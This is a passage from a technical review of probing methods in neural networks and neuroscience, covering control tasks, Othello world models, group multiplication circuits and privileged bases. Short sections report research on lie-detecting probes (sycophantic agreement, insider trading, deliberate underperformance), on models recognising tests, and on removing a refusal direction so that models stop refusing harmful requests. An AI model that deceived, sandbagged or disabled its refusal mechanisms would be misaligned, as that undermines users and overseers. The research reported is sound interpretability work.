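which is +1, −1, −1 and +1, so it gets all four right. But an analyst who concluded from this that the network had computed ab would also be wrong. The network only passed on colour and shape, and the probe combined them. Testing on new trials would not reveal the mistake, because they would show the same four stimuli.

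*Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) describes the same problem in models of atoms and molecules. The researchers removed from the models' activations everything that a linear function of chemical composition could explain, then probed for average atomic mass, which depends only on composition. A linear probe explained about 0% of the variance in mass, as it should have. Boosted decision trees, a flexible method, explained 68–95%, because the activations still contained nonlinear traces of composition from which the trees could recover the mass.

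Even a linear probe can succeed on a variable that is only a by-product of another computation. If we add a unit max(0, a + b), which responds only to the red circle, the weighted sum 2max(0, a + b) − a − b − 1 equals ab for all four stimuli. The unit computes "red and circular", but it also makes XOR linearly readable. The forum post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* considers such by-products as one possible explanation for why XORs are linearly readable in language models even when the models have no obvious use for them.

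### Control tasks and description length

In 2019 researchers were using both linear and MLP probes, with little agreement about which to trust. Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe labels each word as a noun, a verb or one of 43 other types. In the control version, every word gets a random tag and keeps it in every sentence, so "cat" might always be a verb. The network cannot have learned these tags, so the probe has to memorise them. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. This is different from the selectivity of a neuron.

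They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, an early language model:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Probe selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger MLP was only 0.1 points better than the linear probe on real tags, but could memorise nearly all the random ones. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on its first, but more selective (31.4), perhaps because word identity is easier to read from the first layer.

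Other researchers criticised the control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but always has the same tag in a control task, so the ideal probe for the control only memorises each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that looked the least selective by this measure and the most selective by other baselines. Activations contain the identity of the word, which is all a probe needs to memorise its tag, so the control is wrong to assume that they do not help with random tags.

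Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with a measure of effort. Imagine that two people both have the activations, but only one has the labels and must send them to the other in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label a probability p, sending that label costs −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit for p = 1/2 and 3 bits for p = 1/8. In the "online" version, the sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels without a probe. Both people then train the same probe on those labels, use it to encode the next block, retrain it on everything sent so far, and continue. With K possible labels, the total cost is

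L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | hᵢ)

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, and the sum covers all later labels, using whichever probe was current at the time. A rule that the probe can learn from a few examples saves bits almost from the start. Random tags save little until the probe has seen most of the words.

In ELMo's bottom layer, which represents each word without its context, an MLP probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). But the description length, the number of bits needed to send the tags, was 302 kilobits for the random tags and 173 for the real ones. Voita and Titov tried ten versions of the probe. Accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly in eight, and description length ranked them correctly in all ten.

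They also compared ELMo with a copy that kept its trained word vectors but had random weights above them. On a larger tagging dataset, sending the part-of-speech labels took 462 kilobits with the word vectors alone, 294 with the first random layer and 192 with the first trained layer. More than half of the improvement therefore came from arbitrarily mixing each word with its neighbours, and someone who looked only at the trained layer's score would have overestimated the effect of training.

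*Pareto Probing* (2020) recommended reporting a probe's accuracy and complexity together, because researchers can easily game either one by itself.

### Information that the task does not need

A short description length shows that information is easy to extract, but the network may not need it for its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this on networks that classify whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some networks only on past-tense sentences, so tense could not help with the task. For the simplest type of network, a probe could still tell past from present in new sentences with 82.2% accuracy, compared with 82.4% after training on the same amount of mixed-tense data.

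Much of this information came from word vectors that other researchers had already trained on ordinary text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, the probe's accuracy fell to about 61% with either training set, still above the 50% expected by chance. In an artificial task, networks had to report whether two strings began with the same letter. The team inserted the letter "c" at random into half the strings, and a probe could detect whether it was present well above chance. Smaller networks retained less of this useless information, so spare capacity probably helps explain why networks keep it.

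Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) report in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* that probes could read how deeply brackets were nested, but removing that information hardly affected the model's predictions. Other interventions suggested that the model still used some of the information to direct attention.

### The decoder's dictum in neuroscience

Neuroscientists had already had a similar debate about brain scans. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, criticise what they call the decoder's dictum, the idea that being able to decode information from neural activity is strong evidence that the activity represents it. Defenders usually argue that a neuron could decode whatever a linear classifier can. They had already rejected nonlinear classifiers as too powerful for this argument.

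Ritchie and colleagues reply that linear classifiers are also "informationally greedy", because they use any difference between conditions, whether or not the brain does. In one brain-scanning study, a classifier decoded the direction of motion with 86% accuracy from the visual area V1 but only 65% from area V5/MT+, which specialises in motion. This was even though most cells in V5/MT+ encode direction and fewer than half of those in V1 are sensitive to motion. The gap in accuracy seems to come from a bias in how V1's responses appear in the scans.

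Ritchie and colleagues are not fully satisfied by a link between decoding and behaviour either. In another study, researchers could decode a shape's category from a higher visual area only on trials where people answered correctly, while earlier areas carried the category on both correct and incorrect trials. This suggests that people used the higher area, but its activity might only correlate with information used elsewhere. Ritchie and colleagues prefer to test whether the arrangement of activity predicts behaviour as a psychological theory would expect. For example, people categorise objects faster when the brain's response lies further from a classifier's boundary.

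Part of this criticism does not apply to artificial networks, where researchers don't have to infer activity from blood flow. But their classifiers just as readily use any information that separates the categories. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, examined probes that seemed to show that language models recognise when they are being tested. Test questions usually have a distinctive format, and once Devbunova partly controlled for format and genre, the probes mostly tracked the benchmark's structure.

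### Probing practice in 2026

Researchers still teach and use control tasks. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents them as the baseline for probing and says high selectivity indicates that a representation "genuinely encodes" the property. This claim is too strong, because a probe that reads a correlated property can also be selective.

Researchers still disagree about how complex a probe should be. Some want the simplest probe, so that they can credit its success to the network, while others want the most accurate one, because a weak probe underestimates the information in the activations. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) notes the lack of consensus, reports results from both linear and MLP probes, and makes no causal claims. Linear probes remain a strong default. According to *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026), a 2025 evaluation found that sparse autoencoder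 features did not consistently outperform simple linear methods on probing tasks. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) offers a compromise by allowing nonlinear probes, but only from families that stay the same under stretches, rotations and shifts of the activation space.

Controls have become more specific to each experiment. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning would help it answer directly. Earlier states helped more often, so a probe could have scored well by reading only a state's position. The team therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes did better than their controls. The average difference was 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

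In *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026), the researchers erased a feature to test its effect only after a probe for it had passed a threshold fixed in advance and beaten controls with shuffled and random targets. Not all studies are this thorough. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) lists three standard checks for probes of moral content: testing on words left out of training, on paraphrases, and on sentences in which superficial cues no longer match the label. It relies on a different test and leaves the paraphrases for future work.

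More researchers are also comparing what a probe can read with what the model does. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found only a weak overlap between the features that a probe for truth relied on and those that most affected the model's true-or-false answers. The results of such comparisons depend on the experiment's settings. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), researchers inserted a signal into a model's activations and asked the model to locate it. At one setting, the probe was right 83.1% of the time and the model 37.7%, while a probe trained on shuffled labels scored 12.0%. The model scored 89.6% at the setting that was best for its own answers, so the gap at the first setting doesn't show that the model is generally unable to report this information.

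### Predicting activations from features

In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) reverse the usual direction of probing. Their encoding probe, which follows a common method in neuroscience, is a linear regression that predicts the activations from several named features at once. They remove one feature, refit the probe and measure how much the share of unexplained variance increases.

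The difference matters most when features are correlated. Suppose a dataset contains 45 red circles, 45 green squares, 5 red squares and 5 green circles, and the network has only a colour unit, a, which is +1 for red and −1 for green. An ordinary decoding probe for shape can answer "circle" whenever a is +1 and be right 90% of the time, although the network has no shape unit. An encoding probe given both colour and shape explains all the variance in a. Removing shape doesn't change this, so shape contributes nothing. Removing colour leaves 36% of the variance unexplained, because shape has a correlation of 0.8 with a and therefore explains only 0.8² = 64%.

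Colour's measured contribution is therefore 36%, even though colour alone explains all of the activity. The probe assigns the 64% that colour and shape share to neither feature, and the analyst sees this part only by removing both. An encoding probe can correct only for correlated features that the analyst includes, so if colour had been left out, shape would have appeared to explain 64% of the activity.

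Shen and colleagues applied the method to wav2vec2, a speech model. At the best layer for each, a decoding probe identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. But removing phonetic features from the encoding probe hurt its predictions more than removing speaker identity did. The pattern reversed in the top layers of a version trained to recognise speakers, where speech sounds were still decodable but contributed almost nothing to the reconstruction.

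Shen and colleagues also asked whether language models encode grammar or only words that tend to have certain grammatical roles. Removing the grammatical features from the encoding probe made its predictions worse even when it still had a vector for each word. They conclude that grammar contributes something beyond the words themselves. This is reasonable evidence, but the word vectors didn't fully represent the words. A linear classifier could predict parts of speech from them with only 62.8% accuracy, so the grammatical labels may have supplied some information about individual words that the vectors lacked.

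Comparisons between features also depend on how many numbers describe each one. When the team compressed the word vectors from 100 numbers to 25, the vectors' contribution fell to about 57% of its original size. Because the method measures shares of variance, it can make a feature look unimportant even when the network depends on it. Successful decoding doesn't identify the form of the code either. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* simulated a similar method for brain scans and decoded numbers represented in binary by using features of their decimal digits.

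### When a probe fails

A linear probe can fail for many reasons. The information may be absent, or present in a form that no weighted sum can extract, such as the product ab when the network represents only a and b. It may be in another layer or at another token's position. The probe may have had too few examples or too strong a penalty on its weights, or the analyst may have labelled the variable unhelpfully. *Excess Separability* (2026) therefore reads little into a negative result, which means only that a linear probe could not recover the property at the place where the analyst looked.

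Researchers can narrow this down by trying a more flexible probe. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) calls the difference between nonlinear and linear accuracy the "probe gap" and uses it to measure information that is present but that the model's output layer can't read directly. The gap needs cautious interpretation, since it would also be large for ab. If the flexible probe fails too, the information is more likely to be absent. *The Perception-Physics Paradox* (2026) found that a linear probe of an image model made much larger errors on the most intense examples in its dataset. Two kinds of nonlinear probe had the same trouble, so the first probe's linearity was probably not the cause.

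Ravichander and colleagues suggest that a negative result can be more meaningful than a positive one, while Ritchie and colleagues warn against concluding from a negative result that information is absent. The two views are compatible. A network cannot use information that its activations do not contain, so proving that the information is absent would show that the network does not use it, whereas a successful probe cannot show whether the network uses the information. But it is hard to prove absence from one probe's failure.

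A probe's failure may not show that a variable is absent, even if a probe for a similar variable works in the same place. Julien Dubois and colleagues (2015) compared brain scans with recordings from single neurons in areas of the macaque brain that respond to faces. From the scans, they could easily decode the angle from which the monkey saw a face, but in the areas towards the front they could not decode whose face it was, even though the neurons they recorded there represented identity strongly.

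## The choice of variable and how labels decide the answer

What researchers find in an artificial network can depend on which variable they look for, as with the faces in Dubois's brain scans. They can reanalyse the same activations under different labels, and several teams have reached different accounts of how a network works.

### Black and white, or mine and yours

In the board game Othello, two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on 64 squares. A move flips any opposing discs caught in a line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on transcripts of 20 million random legal games. Each token represented the square of one move, so the network received neither the rules nor a picture of the board. Its top choice for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time.

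Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty, to test whether the network tracked the board. Linear probes got at least 20.4% of squares wrong at every layer, while MLP probes got as few as 1.7% wrong. On an untrained network, both kinds got about a quarter or more wrong. The researchers concluded that the network represents the board, but not in a simple linear form.

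Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, did the relabelling mentioned earlier on the same trained network, calling a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player to move and "yours" if not. At the best layer, a linear probe with these labels misclassified 0.4% of squares. With the colour labels, their linear probe misclassified 25% and their nonlinear probe 1.3%.

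The reason is a familiar one. Let c be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, let t be +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's, and let m be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". A black disc on Black's turn and a white disc on White's turn are both "mine", so m = ct. Multiplying both sides by t gives

c = mt

because t² is always 1. Colour is therefore the XOR of ownership and turn, like unit "ab" in the four-stimulus example, so no weighted sum of m and t can produce it.

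A linear probe for colour can still recognise empty squares, which are the same under both sets of labels. The board starts with four discs and gains one per move, so on average about 54% of the squares are filled over a 60-move game. A probe that found every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would be wrong about 27% of the time. The linear colour probes did only slightly better, so they had probably learned very little about colour.

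Both teams also changed the network's internal representation of the board to see whether its predictions would change to match. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations step by step until their nonlinear probe's output for one square changed to a different disc. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the "mine" or "yours" direction. With their method, the network's list of legal moves for the altered board averaged 0.10 mistakes, compared with 0.12 for Li and colleagues' method and 2.72 with no intervention.

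These experiments are good evidence that the network uses the board, but they can't show which labels are better, because on any turn, changing a disc from black to white is the same as changing it from "mine" to "yours" or the reverse. The argument for ownership labels is that one direction works on every turn, whereas a direction for colour would have to reverse after each move. Some attention heads also attended only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's, which fits this reading.

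### Two accounts of group multiplication

The Othello teams both found the board in the network but disagreed about how it was encoded, while two other teams disagreed about the algorithm itself. They trained networks on groups, which are sets of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. Doing one rearrangement and then another always has the same effect as a single rearrangement, which the network has to predict. The network has one hidden layer, where each neuron adds a number that depends on the first rearrangement to a number that depends on the second, and outputs the sum if it is positive.

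*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) concluded that such networks multiply matrices. A clock face shows how this could work. We can represent each hour k by a rotation through 30k degrees, written as a 2 × 2 matrix. Multiplying two of these matrices adds their angles, so 9 and 5 give a rotation of 420°, which is the same as 60°, or 2 o'clock. To read off the answer, the network can rotate back by each candidate hour. If an angle θ remains, the diagonal entries of the resulting matrix add up to 2cos θ, which is 2 for the right answer and about 1.73 for the hours on either side.

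A representation of a group assigns a matrix to each element, so that the matrices multiply in the same way as the elements combine. It is irreducible if it cannot be split into smaller representations. The group of rearrangements of five objects has several irreducible representations. One of the simplest assigns +1 to rearrangements that take an even number of swaps and −1 to those that take an odd number. Another, called the standard representation, uses 4 × 4 matrices.

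Chughtai and colleagues gave four lines of evidence from a network trained on this group. First, the patterns predicted by these two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's 120 outputs. Second, its input weights consisted almost entirely of entries from the representations' matrices. Third, its active hidden neurons fell into two groups, one for each representation, and the team could recover the matrix of the combined rearrangement from them. Fourth, when the team removed the part of the activity explained by that matrix, the network did worse than random guessing, even though the matrix explained only 11% of the variance in the neurons for the standard representation. Removing the parts explained by the separate matrices for the two inputs did not hurt its performance.

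Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, copied this set-up and reached a different conclusion. They noticed that the number a neuron received from one rearrangement often took only a few values, and that rearrangements with the same value formed a coset. A smaller group divides a larger one into equal-sized classes called cosets. For example, sorting the 120 rearrangements by where they send the object in position 5 gives five cosets of 24.

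Suppose a neuron has to detect whether two rearrangements together move an object from position 5 to position 1. The first rearrangement sends the object to some position k, so the second must send k to position 1. In one of Stander's examples, the neuron receives −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 from the first rearrangement, depending on whether the object goes to position 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. From the second, it receives 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on which of those positions is sent to position 1. The two numbers cancel exactly when the positions match. If the sum is positive, the neuron fires, which rules out every answer that moves the object from position 5 to position 1. A partner neuron with the signs reversed fires when the sum is negative. With neurons for all 25 pairs of positions, the network can rule out every wrong answer.

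Stander and colleagues checked every neuron in 228 networks against the cosets of every smaller group inside the full one. Over 99% of the neurons met their threshold for grouping by cosets, and most had almost no variation left within each coset. The team also reasoned that if the neurons only need to distinguish zero from non-zero, replacing max(0, z) with the absolute value |z| should help, because one neuron could then handle both signs. When they tested this change, accuracy stayed perfect and the loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³.

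They argued that the matrix account did not predict this improvement, and that most of Chughtai's evidence was just as compatible with cosets. For instance, counting the cosets that two rearrangements share produces outputs that correlate with those expected from matrices. They also found no sign that the hidden layer multiplied matrices, except in the trivial case of +1 and −1.

### How the two accounts fit together

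Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both teams had described the individual neurons correctly but had not fully explained how they work together. Rearrangements of four objects show how both descriptions can be true. If the objects are the corners of a regular tetrahedron, each rearrangement is a rotation or reflection with its own 3 × 3 matrix. The height of a given corner after a rearrangement is a weighted sum of the matrix's entries, as in Chughtai's account. It also depends only on where that corner ends up, so it is constant within each coset, as in Stander's.

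Wu and colleagues found that the neurons' weights behave like these heights, and proved that any function with both properties must have this form. Their account also explains why networks in the 2023 work learned one representation of the five-object group much more often than another, even though both use 4 × 4 matrices. The common one needs a set of at least 5 points (the equivalent of the tetrahedron's corners), and the rare one needs at least 10. A complete circuit has a neuron for every pair of points, so it needs at least 25 neurons for the common representation and 100 for the rare one.

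To compare the explanations, they turned each into a program that computes a guaranteed minimum accuracy for a network without running every input. On 100 networks trained on the five-object group, the coset program gave a minimum of 0% every time. The program based on their own explanation gave nearly 100% for about half the networks and 0% for most of the rest. They acknowledge that a minimum of 0% is weak evidence against an explanation, because the program uses the worst case for anything the explanation leaves open. But they also repeated Stander's interventions on a network to which the coset account could not apply and got results in the same direction, so the interventions alone can't have established that account.

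Later work has extended both descriptions. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) relaxes the definition of a coset to include elements that behave similarly rather than identically, so the same account also covers networks trained on modular addition. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved that for any finite group, training almost surely drives each neuron towards a single irreducible representation. The proof applies to networks that square each neuron's input instead of using max(0, z) and that train on the complete multiplication table. The theorem supports Chughtai and colleagues' observations of individual neurons, but it does not show that networks multiply matrices as Chughtai and colleagues proposed.

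### Truth and deception

A complete mathematical description of group multiplication helped Wu and colleagues reconcile the two accounts. Truth has no such description, but a reliable probe for it could help show when a language model is lying. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B to separate true from false statements of five kinds: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe ranks every false statement above every true one. Each probe scored above 0.95 on the kind it was trained on and transferred well to the others.

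The probes failed on two kinds of lying, scoring about 0.55. In one, the model abandoned its original answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. In the other, the team prompted the model to pretend to be dishonest and counted true statements as lies because they violated the user's expectations. A probe trained on this second kind scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements. A score below chance makes sense because the training labels had swapped true and false.

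A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one, including tests of insider trading and deliberate underperformance. Ying and colleagues conclude that the model has general directions for truth as well as specific ones. But a probe can look general even if the network has no general variable. Suppose one unit is +1 for true factual statements, −1 for false ones and 0 for everything else, and a second unit is +1 for honest answers, −1 for flattering ones and 0 for everything else. A probe trained only on facts gives the second unit no weight, so it is at chance on flattery. A probe trained on both adds the two units and classifies every example correctly, although neither unit tracks honesty in general.

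Ying and colleagues raise this possibility, and their steering experiment is consistent with it. Pushing a smaller Llama model along most of the specific directions increased its preference for correct answers over wrong ones, while pushing it along the general direction reduced that preference. The effects were small, and the test used only factual questions, which favoured directions learned from facts.

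Even a probe for simple facts can pick up something other than truth. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) trained probes on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France." In layers 4–10 of Llama-3.1-8B, the probes were almost perfect on new sentences of the same type. On negated sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia," their AUROC was close to 0, which means they consistently ranked false statements above true ones.

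One variable that would produce this pattern is whether the city and country match. If they do, the sentence is true without "not" and false with it. Truth is then the product of matching and polarity (whether the sentence contains "not"), just as disc colour is the product of ownership and turn. In the middle layers, probes trained on sentences without "not" also worked on the negated ones, so the network had probably combined matching and polarity by then.

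The choice of layer affects the conclusion. Lennart Bürger and colleagues (2024) proposed that models represent truth in two dimensions, one that reverses with negation and one that does not. Poulis and colleagues found that at layer 12, where Bürger's team looked, each dimension explained about 33% of the truth-related variance. At layer 7, the dimension that reverses explained about 38% and the other about 10%, but by the middle layers the one that does not reverse explained more. The two-dimensional account seems to describe one stage of the model's computation.

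The task and the prompt also affect what a probe finds. A probe trained to judge claims about how many of two cities are in a country scored only 0.57 on claims about five cities, while a probe trained on the five-city claims scored 0.82. When the question "Is the following correct?" came before a simple factual statement, the truth direction was nearly perpendicular to the one found without the question.

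### One refusal direction or several

Researchers usually find a refusal direction by subtracting a model's average activation on harmless prompts from its average on prompts it should refuse. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction of this kind controls refusal. Removing it made models refuse fewer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, repeated the calculation for 11 categories, including harmful requests, requests with missing information, and requests that treated the model as a person. The cosines between the resulting directions were typically 0.4–0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. Yet adding any of the directions had a similar effect, raising refusals of harmful and harmless prompts together. The choice of direction mainly changed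 how the model refused, for example by citing a policy or asking for clarification.

Similar effects under steering are weak evidence that two directions encode the same thing. If their cosine is 0.5, steering along one also steers half as strongly along the other, so doubling the strength makes up the difference. Joad's team chose strengths that produced refusals of at least 90% of harmful prompts, which left little room for the directions' effects to differ. Cosines are not decisive either. Ying and colleagues found that ordinary cosines explained only 56% of the variation in how well truth probes transferred, while a version weighted by the variance of the data explained 98%.

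Removing a direction was more informative. Without the safety direction, models almost stopped refusing on safety grounds, but they still declined roughly 30–50% of requests in categories unrelated to safety. Some sparse autoencoder features were likewise active across many kinds of refusal, while others were specific to a few. One direction seems enough to push a model towards refusing, but it leaves out much of what distinguishes one kind of refusal from another.

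Tom Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) had already argued that safety refusal alone involves several dimensions. They described a cone, a set of directions made by mixing a few basic ones in positive amounts. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, fitted cones to three models. The gap between harmful and harmless prompts shrank quickly after the first basic direction. In the most difficult group of languages, even the first direction hardly separated them. The study attributes this to the models' failure to represent the harm in the request, so the label "harmful" no longer matched anything that could activate the refusal direction.

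Subtracting averages can also mix refusal with anything else that differs between the two sets of prompts. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) examined a small model that sometimes declined questions because it did not know the answer. The difference in averages reflected the topic of the questions and how current they were, while a trained probe mostly detected the hedging words that open a refusal. The study did not test whether the direction for these refusals matches the one for safety refusals, so "refusal" may cover two unrelated variables even when the opening words are alike.

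### Function, correlate or bundle

These cases suggest that an analyst's label can be a function of a network's variables, a correlate of one of them, or a bundle of several.

| Relation | Example | Observation that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Disc colour, which depends on ownership and turn | A linear probe fails on all turns together but works on one player's turns, and its direction reverses on the other's |
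| Correlate | Truth in plain sentences, which goes with whether city and country match | The probe works until new inputs break the link, then drops to chance or reverses |
| Bundle | Refusal, which covers several reasons for declining | Removing the direction for one kind leaves other kinds largely intact |

The relation between a label and a network's variables depends on the inputs as well as the network. Truth correlates perfectly with matching on plain sentences alone, but it is a function of matching and polarity once the data include negated sentences. An analyst can distinguish the two relations by breaking the correlation and training a more flexible probe. If the network has only the correlated variable, the new probe will also fail. For instance, if a network has only a colour unit, and half the circles and half the squares are red, the network contains no information about shape.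 If the label is a function of variables in the network, the flexible probe can succeed even if the network never computes the label.

When a function involves only one variable, which label is most natural may be a matter of taste. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that calculates gravity and has a neuron whose activation equals the square of the distance between two objects. An analyst could call this a nonlinear code for distance or a linear code for distance squared. Both descriptions are accurate, but the second fits the computation better because the force depends on the square.

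A bundle of separate variables is hardest to tell from a general variable, because a probe trained on every part will work in both cases. A better test is to leave one part out of training, as Bernardi and colleagues did with conditions in their monkey experiments. The probe should then work on the missing part only if the variable is general. Ying's joint probe was trained on examples of every kind of lie it was tested on, so its success fits either explanation. The transfer among the five kinds of true statement is better evidence of something shared.

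### The value of a good guess

Choosing variables in advance can be useful, because many discoveries begin with a good guess. Li and colleagues chose labels that did not suit the network but still found that it tracked the board. Chughtai and colleagues started from earlier work on clock-like addition and guessed that its rotations were a special case of group representations. Even an open-ended search needs someone to interpret its results. Stander and colleagues began by looking at the neurons' responses, but they needed group theory to recognise the clusters as cosets.

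A guess is more convincing when it predicts something that wasn't used to choose it. The coset account predicted that using absolute values would help, and Wu's account explained which representations networks learn most often.

A good guess can also help researchers find where their explanation stops working. Nanda and colleagues used their accurate ownership probe to find the layer at which the network had the whole board right, and compared it with the layer at which it had the legal moves right. They expected the board to come first, but from about the middle of the game, the network increasingly often had the moves right before the board. Changing the network's representation of the board late in the game still changed its predictions, so the team suspects that the network also has a simpler way of finding legal moves when few squares are empty.

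## The choice of basis and whether neurons are the right axes

Nanda's team had a good label for each Othello disc, but they still had to fit a direction for it because they could not assume that any single coordinate of the network represented "mine". A basis is the set of axes along which an analyst describes activations. Recording a network gives one basis by default, with an axis for each unit, but other bases describe the same activity just as fully. Activity that looks mixed along the unit axes can therefore separate into distinct features when described along different ones.

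### The same points on new axes

Suppose a network has only the units "a" and "b", for colour and shape. We can replace them with

u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2

which turns the axes by 45 degrees (and reverses one of them, which makes no difference here).

| Stimulus | Unit "a" | Unit "b" | Unit "u" | Unit "v" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | +1 | +1 | +1.41 | 0 |
| Red square | +1 | −1 | 0 | +1.41 |
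| Green circle | −1 | +1 | 0 | −1.41 |
| Green square | −1 | −1 | −1.41 | 0 |

The arrangement of the points stays the same. The red circle and the red square are 2 apart on both sets of axes, since √(1.41² + 1.41²) = 2, and the red circle and the green square are 2.83 apart on both. Every linear readout survives too. The readout w₁a + w₂b + c gives the same values as

((w₁ + w₂)/√2)u + ((w₁ − w₂)/√2)v + c

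so a linear probe for colour can do equally well with either pair. RSA cannot tell the pairs apart, because it uses only distances. PCA cannot choose between them either, because the variance here is 1 in every direction.

A neuroscientist recording one unit at a time would still describe the two networks differently. Unit "a" responds only to colour. Unit "u" averages +0.71 for red and for circles, and −0.71 for green and for squares, so it looks like a mixed neuron that depends equally on colour and shape. Which description is better depends on whether anything in the network acts on the units one at a time, and the geometry cannot show that.

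### What makes a basis privileged

A basis is privileged if the network's architecture or training treats it differently from its rotations. The usual cause is a nonlinear function that acts on each unit separately, such as max(0, z). Applying this function to "a" and "b" turns the four stimuli, in the order of the table, into (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), which are still distinct. Applying it to "u" and "v" gives (1.41, 0), (0, 1.41), (0, 0) and (0, 0). The two green stimuli coincide, so no later layer can separate them.

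In a transformer, MLP neurons pass through a function of this kind, but the coordinates of the residual stream do not.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of basis matters in practice. They looked for the units that make Llama 3.1 8B produce the right verb, such as "are" after "The parents" and "is" after "The parent". They scored each unit's influence on the verb, kept the highest-scoring units, and set all the others to their average activation. If the kept units are a good set, the model still favors the right verb, and removing those units instead should eliminate that preference.

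Arora and colleagues studied subject-verb agreement using two bases: the MLP neurons and the coordinates of the MLP layer's output, which is a fixed linear transformation of the neurons. The sets of neurons needed to account for the behaviour were about 100 times smaller than the sets of output coordinates. With a better way of scoring influence, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect results, which put neurons level with the learned dictionaries that many researchers use instead. They suggest that the neurons did better than the output coordinates because only the neurons form a privileged basis. That explanation fits, although subject-verb agreement is a simple behaviour and the test sentences followed four templates.

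Training can also privilege a basis. Plain gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to the gradient, which lists how the error responds to each weight. Rotating the axes changes the numbers that describe the step, but not the step itself. Adam, the optimiser used to train many language models, divides each entry of the gradient by a running estimate of that entry's size. For a gradient of (3, 1), its first step is proportional to (1, 1). On axes turned like "u" and "v", the same gradient is (2.83, 1.41), and Adam again steps along (1, 1), which on the original axes is the direction (1, 0). Adam's path therefore depends on which axes the programmer used. Anthropic's researchers found that the coordinates of the residual stream were less arbitrary than the architecture implies, and they considered Adam the most likely cause.

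In brains, firing rates cannot fall below zero, and every spike uses energy. Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, argue that these two constraints push neurons towards coding one variable each. With the four stimuli, keeping unit "a" from going negative means adding 1 to its response, so it fires at 2 for red and 0 for green, averaging 1. Unit "b" also averages 1. Units "u" and "v" need 1.41 added, so each averages 1.41. The rotated pair carries the same information and keeps the same distances between stimuli, but uses 41% more spikes.

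The reduction in the penalty depends on the inputs. It is largest when every combination of extreme values occurs, as with the four stimuli, and Whittington and Dorrell note that neurons should separate variables only when the inputs fill a sufficiently square region. The type of penalty also matters. Rotating (3, 4) into (5, 0) lowers total activity from 7 to 5 but leaves the sum of squares at 25, so a penalty on total activity favours particular axes, while a penalty on squared activity does not by itself.

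They also show what a privileged basis offers an analyst, using a simulated XOR task with a third input that separates the two answers by a small or large gap. With a large gap, a network with one hidden layer relies on the third input and represents the four stimuli with two neurons. With a small gap, it uses four neurons, one for each stimulus. An analyst looking at the neurons can see at once which solution the network has learned. The example is artificial, but it is evidence against the view that only the population's geometry matters. They also point out that place cells and grid cells can look very similar after PCA, though researchers think the two types do different jobs.

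Even in a privileged basis, the axes need not match the variables an analyst would name. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a network that multiplies two numbers. Neurons of the max(0, z) kind can approximate the two squares in

xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

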